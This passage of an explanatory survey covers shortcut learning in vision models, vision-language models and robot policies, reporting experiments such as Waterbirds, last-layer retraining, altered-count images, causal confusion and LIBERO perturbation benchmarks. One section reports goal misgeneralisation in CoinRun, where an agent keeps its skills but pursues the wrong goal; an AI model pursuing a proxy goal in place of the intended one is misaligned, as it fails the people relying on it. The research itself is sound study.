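| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Better training reduced this reliance on local shape in ResNet-50, but EfficientNet still showed it despite a modern training recipe.

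The comparison across columns is less reliable because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The researchers also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces. Comparisons within a column are safer because people and networks were tested on the same alteration. People lost 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so this network depended on texture much more than people did.

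The two designs can also give different results when both are working properly, because a conflict test measures which cue outweighs the other, while a removal test measures whether the remaining cues are enough. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each category, with texture contributing 2 points and shape 1. A picture of a cat with elephant skin gets 2 points for elephant and 1 for cat, so the network answers "elephant". It follows texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is zero. If someone removes the texture from an ordinary picture of a cat, cat still has 1 point and every other category has none, so the network's accuracy does not fall.

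Part of the dispute is over definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same everywhere in a region, so a crowd of bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises small pieces but relies little on how they fit together could therefore be texture-biased in one paper and reliant on local shape in the other. Both sets of results are compatible with such a network, at least for CNNs trained in the older way.

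The conflict test is more relevant to shortcut learning because it introduces a false cue. But a model can rely heavily on a cue without taking a shortcut. ResNet-50 relied more on colour when Burgert and colleagues trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on aerial and satellite images. Colour can be a legitimate sign of disease in a tissue sample, and a field seen from above appears largely as texture.

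### Waterbirds and the worst group

The background behind a bird is a clearer case, since moving a duck to a forest does not change what kind of bird it is. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are in front of water and 95% of landbirds are in front of land. In the test set, each type appears equally often on both backgrounds.

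Bird type and background together define four groups. If $\pi_g$ is a group's share of the training set and $A_g$ the network's accuracy on new pictures from that group, the two usual scores are

$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_{g}\pi_g A_g,\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g A_g$$

Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, so the average estimates how the network would do on similar data. Their standard ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The last column below shows one set of group accuracies that would give these scores. It assumes waterbirds on land were the worst group, and the accuracies for the other three groups are invented. The column before it is for a rule that uses only the background.

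| Group | Training pictures | Share | Background rule | Example network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 95% |
| **Average, weighted by share** | | | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| **Average, groups weighted equally** | | | 50.0% | 83.6% |
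| **Worst group** | | | 0% | 60% |

A rule that classifies birds by background alone still has a weighted average accuracy of 95%. If the example network got every waterbird on land wrong, its weighted average would fall by only 0.7 points. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that conventionally trained Waterbirds networks average 98.1% when groups are weighted as in the training data and 88.1% when they are weighted equally, but score 70.7% on the worst group.

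The networks of Sagawa and colleagues fitted every training picture, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy on new pictures was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Training to the end raised worst-group accuracy to 60%. The theory of strong cues predicts this order of learning.

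The researchers also trained the network to minimize its loss on the worst group instead of its average loss. With standard settings, this raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. Adding a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents the network from fitting every training picture, raised it further to 84.6%. Combined with the ordinary training goal, the same penalty did harm, leaving worst-group accuracy at 21.3%. A network that can't fit every picture fails on the rare cases first, unless its training goal protects them. Such a goal requires someone to have identified the cue and labelled every training picture with its group.

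### Retraining only the last layer

A network can score poorly on the worst group even when it has learned to tell the birds apart. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by placing the test birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on pictures whose background matched the bird 95% of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on grey. When the background always matched in training, the scores were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained with evenly mixed backgrounds scored 91.9% and 94.7%.

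A network can do badly on pictures where the background conflicts with the bird and almost perfectly when the background is removed, because it can recognise the bird but a conflicting background often outweighs it. Kirichenko and colleagues located much of the problem in the last layer, which multiplies each activation from the layer before it by a weight and adds up the results. They found that a network's score for a picture from the Waterbirds dataset is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a waterbird on land gets $+2$ for the bird and $-3$ for the background, where a positive total means "waterbird". The total is $-1$, which is wrong. If the background counts only a fifth as much, the total becomes $2-0.6=1.4$, which is right.

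Their remedy is therefore to train a network in the usual way, discard its last layer, freeze the others, and fit a new last layer to a small set of pictures in which the four groups are equally common. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly higher than with training that protects the worst group throughout (91.4%). Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps when it matches the bird. The method also worked on photographs that were not composites. In a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the pictures show blond men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

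Given these results, the claim that a model "does not learn" a concept could mean either that its activations lack the information or that its answers do not follow it. For Waterbirds, the activations contained the information, but the answers often followed the background instead. However, separating waterbirds from landbirds in one collection of photographs does not require a general concept of a waterbird.

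The networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so some of the features the new last layer used may date from before the networks saw Waterbirds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit above a second image, as in the simplicity-bias experiments. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still identify the second image with high accuracy if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It did poorly only when the digit was perfectly predictive and the second image showed a car or a truck, which was much harder to learn. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of the training pictures, a new last layer could identify the vehicles too.

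Retraining only the last layer did less to reduce reliance on texture. Fitting a new last layer to the repainted ImageNet pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them had raised it to 81.4%. The last layer therefore accounts for about a fifth of the increase, and the rest depends on what the earlier layers compute.

Later work qualifies the claim that last-layer retraining is sufficient. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and examined why it works. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the retrained networks remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

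Another difficulty is that the makeup of a group can change. The waterbirds on land might be mostly gulls in one set of images and mostly mallards in another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests with such shifts. Last-layer retraining deteriorated substantially on coloured digits, and most of the existing methods in the comparison lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species changed. A good worst-group score therefore applies only to the groups as they were defined and sampled, and it does not measure reliance on cues that were not used to define them.

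### Familiar things with one detail changed

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words, and it has learned a great deal about what things normally look like. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this knowledge overrides what is in the picture. The researchers used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, and included optical illusions and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. In the animal pictures, the cue is the kind of animal, which predicts the number of legs almost perfectly in ordinary photographs, but the right answer depends on the legs in the picture.

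Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. Their average accuracy fell to 17.05% on the altered versions, and to 2.12% on those with extra legs. About three quarters of all answers were the familiar count, such as four legs for a puma or three stripes for an Adidas logo. The pattern grids were new, yet more than half of the wrong counts on them followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. This suggests that the models' expectations need not come from knowledge of the world.

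Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Only about half of the answers that moved away from the familiar number became correct, so the models also had some trouble counting. People working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%, so some of the pictures were hard for them too. For the animals, Vo and colleagues have more direct evidence that the models could detect the extra leg. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of the models' vision encoders, predicted the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. The probe may have picked up other traces of the editing, but the result resembles the one for Waterbirds, in that information was available that the models' answers did not reflect.

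Scores on this test have since risen, though very unevenly. ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, the Chinese technology company's 2026 announcement of a new family of models, includes these results:

| Model | Score on the test by Vo and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.2 High | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro High | 50.6 |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 74.8 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 |

The best of the five models in the original comparison had scored 20.25%, and models trained specifically to count had averaged 36.02%. These scores are only roughly comparable with the newer result, because the two research groups may have prompted the models and averaged scores across questions differently. The test had also been public for months, so developers could have trained on similar pictures. Still, a score of 77.4% makes it hard to argue that vision-language models as a class cannot overcome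 the familiar answer.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger test, removes some of the doubts about difficulty. It uses 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, for example a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The researchers mostly kept the numbers small and checked every picture by hand. Twenty-five people judged each picture, and the majority answer was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two models with public weights did best on the altered pictures, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%.

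These models do count to some extent, because they got some of the altered pictures right, and a model that always gave the normal number would have scored zero. But in 77% of their errors they gave the normal number, which would be unlikely if they were merely bad at counting. They overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the normal number 64% to 67% of the time when a part was missing, compared with 22% to 36% when parts had been added.

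Alzahrani and colleagues then tested what triggers the familiar answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so recognising the parrot in the picture seems to be enough to trigger it. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some images were digitally altered, and telling them to count only what is visible, also added 4.3 points but hardly changed people's scores. The main results come from runs with reasoning switched off, which could have put the models at a disadvantage. Letting four of them reason at length before answering raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on average, but the four did not include Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

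## Experiments that plant a shortcut in a robot's training data

Because a robot's actions affect what its sensors record next, a policy's inputs often contain traces of what the demonstrator has just done. Demonstrators usually continue what they were doing, so those traces predict the next action well. Researchers have deliberately added such traces to training data. They have also trained policies on data that paired rewards with particular places, or tasks with particular camera positions, then removed the pairing to see what the policies did.

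### Past actions that give away the next one

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that brakes only when the light is on will fit the recordings well. On the road, it will not brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. With the dashboard hidden, the network drives better even though it has less information. Causal confusion is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies an expert's action as its cause, when in this example the light is an effect of braking.

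To test the idea, the researchers added the previous action to the input of two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a symbol on the screen. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without it. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. Across the tasks, networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or never caught up.

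The driving results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from earlier work follow the same pattern. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, yet it drove only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot expose the problem, because the expert's previous action predicts the next one just as well there. To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off, then chose which inputs to keep by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

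In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied the most common form of causal confusion, which they call the copycat problem: a policy learns to repeat the previous action. It can do this even if the previous action isn't in the input, as long as it can infer that action from the last two images. Suppose a recording contains 100 decisions and the driver switches from braking to accelerating once, when the light turns green. A policy that only repeats the previous action would be right 99 times, but it would never drive off. Wen and colleagues proposed that the problem arises when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations.

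To test for the shortcut, a small network was trained to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six simulated control tasks, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the imitator and 0.69 for the expert. One two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to receive less reward. This may be partly because a robot that has fallen over or got stuck acts predictably.

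The evidence on newer policies is mixed. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the measurement with a long history of observations as input. Regression policies, which output a single best guess, again behaved more predictably than the demonstrators. Diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into a movement much as flow matching does, had the opposite problem, in that their actions depended too little on earlier ones. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories did little harm given enough data and a suitable architecture. They suspect that overfitting to small datasets caused the harm they did see, and add that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion applies to diffusion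 policies.

### Readings from the robot's own joints

Many policies also receive proprioception, such as readings of the arm's joint angles or of the gripper's position and how far it is open. These readings contain no information about where an object is. But if the table is the same height in every demonstration, the policy can learn when to close the gripper from the gripper's height alone.

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. The results table gives the number of successes out of 30.

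| Input to the policy | 80 cm (as in training) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and readings | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings shifted by hand to match the new height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random noise added to the height reading | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row shows most clearly that the policy relied on a shortcut. Correcting the readings restored every success, so the policy could do the task at the new heights and had failed because of the readings. On LIBERO, the average score was 93.8% with readings and 94.5% without them, so the benchmark did not reveal the problem.

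Varying the training data helped little. After training on demonstrations at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm, the policy that received readings succeeded in only 11.7% of trials at 72 and 90 cm. Removing the readings also has drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues report that image-only policies may need more fine-tuning when the background changes. Their image-only policy also failed every trial at a table height of 100 cm until they removed the overhead camera, after which it succeeded every time. The policy may have relied on the overhead view as a new shortcut, or the unfamiliar view may have disrupted it.

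Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, investigated when proprioceptive readings do harm during a task. Adding the readings lowered the success rate on all eight simulated tasks, for example from 91.8% to 78.4% on picking up an object and placing it. The researchers then had an image-only policy carry out an assembly task, but switched to the policy with readings for ten time steps. The switch lowered the success rate only slightly during a steady movement, but noticeably when the arm had to find its next target, which requires vision.

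Their explanation resembles gradient starvation. The readings reduce the loss quickly, so the part of the network that processes images learns less. When Lu and colleagues slowed learning from the readings around changes of movement, the policy with readings beat the image-only policy on all eight tasks. On threading, a precision task, it scored 53.0%, compared with 43.6% for the image-only policy. The readings are therefore useful, and the harm came from how ordinary training used them.

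### A coin at the end of the level

Shortcuts also arise in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall, so an agent that had learned to go right would earn the same reward as one that had learned to get the coin.

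When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. Getting stuck or dying would instead be a capability failure.

The agent might also have learned to head for the wall, so the researchers built levels with a wall it could pass through. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and attribution maps highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different rules from the same experience, so inspecting the critic alone would have suggested the wrong explanation for the agent's behaviour.

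Success rates are also hard to interpret here, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the agent's path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored the coin.

A few exceptions in training can change what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them elsewhere. Agents in mazes needed more variation. One trained with cheese in the upper right corner kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

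Exceptions to the shortcut help more when training concentrates on them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested training methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. In the cheese environment, agents trained this way learned to seek the cheese rather than the corner, even when only 1% of the available levels placed the cheese away from the corner.

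### How varied the robot data are

Robot datasets contain few such exceptions, according to the measurements of Xing and colleagues. They used pretrained vision networks to turn the first image of each recording in Open X-Embodiment into a vector $x$ of length 1. Their diversity score compares random pairs of images from the same sub-dataset:

$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-20\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}\big]}$$

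Identical images give a score of 1. Every robot sub-dataset scored far below the large collections of photographs used to train vision models. Even DROID, a newer dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower than those collections. But the exponential in the score exaggerates such gaps. If every pair of images had a squared distance of 0.25, the score would be about 148, and if the squared distance were 0.5, it would be about 22,000.

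A similar measure for pairs from different sub-datasets showed fragmentation. The sub-datasets are never very different, because nearly all the recordings show indoor tabletops, but they rarely overlap. Only 13 of the 351 possible pairs of sub-datasets (3.7%) have any task in common. Some sub-datasets are also fragmented internally. In one from Carnegie Mellon University, the scene and the task change together.

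### Crossing viewpoints and positions

These measurements show that the data contain the conditions for shortcuts. Xing and colleagues tested whether such conditions produce shortcuts by building small training sets from LIBERO's Spatial suite. They removed one of the two bowls, so that the ten tasks differed only in where the remaining bowl started and in the matching instruction. Half of the training data showed the bowl in position set A from viewpoint range A, and the other half showed it in position set B from viewpoint range B. For the test, they swapped the pairings, showing positions from set B from viewpoints in range A and vice versa.

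People watched a video of every test run and scored it. A run got 1 if the policy clearly showed the behaviour that went with that viewpoint in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully. The average score is the degree of shortcut learning. Together with the success rate, it helps to distinguish shortcuts from a lack of skill.

The researchers tested a diffusion policy without language input, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0, which they fine-tuned from its pretrained weights. When the viewpoint ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded in the crossed test. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together first reduced their reliance on the shortcut and then produced successes. At an intermediate stage, policies no longer followed the viewpoint but could not yet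 do the task. π0 also learned the shortcut, despite its pretraining on large robot datasets.

Using more bowl positions in each half also helped the two VLAs, but not the diffusion policy. Xing and colleagues suggest that the diffusion policy had trouble identifying what mattered in the image because it received no instructions.

Adding viewpoints lowered success when the viewpoint was tied to the task. In one comparison, MiniVLA's success in the crossed test fell to zero when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own. With ten equally common tasks, knowing which of two viewpoints is in use narrows the possibilities to five tasks, whereas with ten viewpoints it identifies the task exactly. The result fits the mutual-information account of spurious correlations.

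### The same test on a real arm

For a test outside simulation, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm watched by two cameras. One set of 20 demonstrations showed the arm putting a bag of tissues on a plate, filmed only from the left. Another 20 showed it doing the same with a bag of snacks, filmed only from the right. Both bags were on the table every time, so the instruction was needed to tell which one to move unless the policy used the viewpoint. The researchers then swapped the viewpoints and compared two remedies:

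| Training data | Degree of shortcut learning | Success rate with viewpoints swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both sides | 0 | 0.75 |
| With computer-generated views from the other side | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object removed the shortcut, even though nobody had filmed the first two from the missing side. A quarter of the runs still failed, but the scorers saw no sign of the shortcut in them, so those failures probably reflect the robot's limited skill. Each condition had only ten trials, and the third object also added more demonstrations, which may explain some of the improvement.

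Another experiment tied the object to more than one cue. The arm handled a banana on a yellow tablecloth, seen from the left, and a watermelon without a tablecloth, seen from the right. The researchers then swapped the two objects in the training images and changed the instructions to match, which lowered the degree of shortcut learning from 0.8 to 0.25. In SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces scenes from two real robot datasets, the same method lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.68. That figure measures whether the policy went for the right object, and the researchers did not focus on whether it completed the task.

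Later work suggests that shortcut learning depends on the model as well as the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found that VLAs with different vision-language backbones differ substantially in how easily they learn visual shortcuts. Their training method discourages the network from using visual cues to identify the task, and it often eliminated the shortcuts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) also uses a crossed viewpoint test on LIBERO, and counts how often a policy performs a task associated with the viewpoint instead of the one in the instruction.

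### Policies that never receive an instruction

Researchers don't need to plant a shortcut if the existing data already make the instruction redundant. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested this by training a VLA without instructions. They compared it with a normally trained model of the same kind on LIBERO and on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. The table gives success rates as percentages.

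| Benchmark | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

The ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite share one starting scene, so a score of 9.8% is about what a policy would get by picking one of the ten at random. On the other benchmarks, a policy can nearly always identify the task from the scene, so a high score there is not evidence that it follows instructions.

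Lian and colleagues go further and argue that standard VLAs often ignore their instructions. The pilot does not establish this, because a policy that can succeed without an instruction may still use one when given it. The normally trained model clearly used its instructions in the Goal suite.

Their third experiment has the same limitation. Trained on two large sets of real recordings, the model without instructions reached a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the normal model. But it almost never succeeded in SIMPLER, while the normal model succeeded in 55.2% of trials, so the normal model must have learned something the other had not. A training method that rewards movements from which the instruction can be inferred raised the success rate to 66.5%, which suggests that the normal model was still making too little use of language.

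### Whether planted shortcuts resemble natural ones

Planted shortcuts give strong evidence about causes because researchers know the cue, can predict the specific wrong movement it should produce, and can check whether the error disappears when they break the planted link in the training data. The crossed viewpoint test meets the stricter standard that Pfungst's critics asked for with Clever Hans, because it presents a false cue and predicts the mistake. It shows that a policy can learn a given shortcut under given conditions, but not how common such shortcuts are, especially since Xing and colleagues searched for the viewpoint ranges at which behaviour changed.

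Most of these experiments also made the cue perfectly reliable in training, which is rare in real data. An experiment in *CUPID* (2025), a paper on selecting robot demonstrations, showed that a weaker correlation can also do serious harm. A robot arm had to pull a book off a shelf, sideways if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. The two movements were equally common in training, but sideways pulls occurred more often in front of a white background. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis that reports the same experiment, the policy succeeded in only 44% of trials in front of white. It often pulled sideways and made the upper book fall. Removing the demonstrations that contributed most to the failures raised success to 84%.

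Policies trained on data without a planted shortcut make some similar errors. Xing and colleagues took three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment and told them to put a spoon on a towel in the SIMPLER simulator. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task comes from one sub-dataset and the can task exists only in another, so we would expect this error from a policy that chooses its task by the look of the scene.

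*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) reports a more ambiguous case, in which a grocery-packing robot trained on standard demonstrations packed chewing gum when told to pack soap. The policy may have learned a shortcut, or it may have failed to recognise the soap.

Even in the clearer case, the cue is unknown. The room, camera angle, lighting or robot could each have led the three policies to the can. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine which correlations such policies use, and they call for interpretability methods that could identify them.

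## Robot benchmarks re-run with small changes

Researchers can rarely tell which cue a policy relies on when it was trained on ordinary demonstrations. They can narrow the possibilities by changing one thing at a time in a benchmark the policy already passes. Several research groups did this with LIBERO in 2025 and 2026 and found that policies depend heavily on where objects stood in training. But the policies differ in whether the scene or the instruction leads the arm to those positions.

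### When the objects move

Zhou and colleagues released LIBERO-PRO in October 2025. It alters LIBERO's tasks in five ways: changing the objects' colour, texture or size; moving the objects; rewording the instruction; replacing the task with one that uses only objects and actions from the training data; and changing the surroundings. The researchers tested policies that developers had already fine-tuned on LIBERO, with 50 rollouts per task. The table gives percentage success rates on the Goal suite.

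| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 92 | 97 |
| Look of the objects | 96 | 94 | 97 |
| Positions of the objects | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Wording of the instruction | 98 | 93 | 97 |
| Different task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surroundings | 98 | 39 | 46 |

When the objects moved, OpenVLA and π0 also failed on the other three suites, except that π0 completed two of the Object tasks in 10% of rollouts. π0.5 scored 20% on Spatial, 17% on Object and 8% on Long.

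The 38% average for π0.5 comes from succeeding in 88% to 98% of rollouts on four of the ten tasks and in none on the other six. A policy that located objects correctly but imprecisely would probably lose some success on every task. π0.5's success seems to have depended on the particular new arrangement, so 38% is a poor estimate of how often it would succeed after objects were moved arbitrarily.

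Zhou and colleagues also replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup. The instruction was still to pick up the salad dressing, but the arm picked up the soup with the same movement. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies recall stored movements, but a policy that goes to a familiar place and then uses its cameras to grasp whatever is there would behave in much the same way. Grant and colleagues examined the stored-movement explanation by overwriting a policy's activations.

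### What an unchanged score under new wording means

All three policies did about as well with reworded instructions as with the originals. They may have understood that "grab" means the same as "pick up", or they may have ignored the words. To test this, Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction in the salad dressing task with nonsense such as "xxx", and the arm still put the dressing into the basket. If a policy succeeds whatever the instruction is, its success with a reworded instruction is not evidence that it understands language.

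In the Goal suite, the starting scene does not identify the task, so OpenVLA must have used the reworded instructions to score 98%, even if it only recognised a familiar word such as "stove". Its unchanged score is therefore good evidence that it tolerates rewording. An unchanged score is hardly any evidence of this in a suite where the scene does identify the task, because the model can succeed there without using the instructions.

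### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, *LIBERO-Plus*, with 10,030 altered tasks. They moved the external camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene or tilted it, and started the robot's joints at different angles. They used a language model to rewrite instructions, for example by adding irrelevant chat or describing an object without naming it. The other changes were to lighting, background textures, image noise and object layout. The table gives success rates as percentages.

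| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 13.8 | 56.4 | 10.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5 | 6.0 | 31.9 | 38.7 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 58.8 | 79.5 | 70.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 85.0 | 88.7 | 76.8 |
| Background texture | 34.8 | 81.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 49.9 |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 68.9 | 74.2 | 69.9 |
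| All variants | 15.6 | 53.6 | 69.6 | 55.8 |

Backgrounds often mislead image classifiers, but new background textures did little harm to the newer policies here. Changes of viewpoint and starting pose did the most harm. The wrist camera helped OpenVLA-OFT with changes of viewpoint because only the external camera moved. In another test, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials with the external image blacked out, but success fell to nearly zero when both images were black. These policies therefore needed some visual input to complete the task and were not replaying movements blindly.

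The layout score combines the results of adding unfamiliar objects to the scene and moving the target object. The added objects hardly affected several of the policies, including π0, but moving the target lowered their success considerably. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the target is usually placed instead of what it is.

Real scenes usually differ from the training data in several ways at once, so the researchers also combined changes in pairs. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is a covariance, which works out as

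$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

The interaction between two changes is zero if each multiplies the success rate by the same factor whether or not the other is present. Suppose a policy succeeds 96% of the time normally, 60% with a moved camera and 80% with a noisy image. If the effects were independent, it would succeed $0.60\times0.80/0.96=50\%$ of the time with both. The measured interactions for OpenVLA-OFT were consistently negative, meaning that pairs of changes did more harm than the separate results predict. Tests that change one thing at a time will therefore tend to overestimate how well such a policy performs in a new place.

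### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Moving an object often makes the robot's movement harder or easier as well as breaking a learned association. To separate these effects, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained SmolVLA to pick up one of five household objects in a simulator. The instruction named the object, and the grasping skill was the same each time. The table had five regions, and each object appeared in three of them during training. The test put objects in regions where they had not appeared, so every object and region was familiar and only the pairings were new.

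SmolVLA succeeded in 44% of trials with familiar pairings and in none with new ones. The gripper ended within five centimetres of the requested object in every familiar trial, but in only 2% of the new ones. The model still grasped something in 31 of the 100 new trials. If it had chosen among the five objects at random, about six of those grasps would have been correct, but none was. This suggests that the model responded to an object's name by moving the arm to the regions where that object had stood in training.

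Emukpere and colleagues also retrained SmolVLA with increasingly varied object positions. It succeeded in 90% of trials when each object stayed within an area of 4 by 6 cm, which is similar to LIBERO, but in only 2% when objects could be anywhere on a surface of 35 by 50 cm. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the policy failing to select the right object. A lack of skill seems at least as important, because the share of trials in which the policy grasped anything fell from 98% to 12%, and it succeeded in only 15% of trials when the table held a single object and there was nothing to select.

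π0.5 also did poorly, with 6% success when objects could stand anywhere. The researchers had trained only its action expert and left the rest of the network frozen, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Their experiments cover one skill in simulation, and the test with new pairings used only SmolVLA.

### When the scene overrides the instruction

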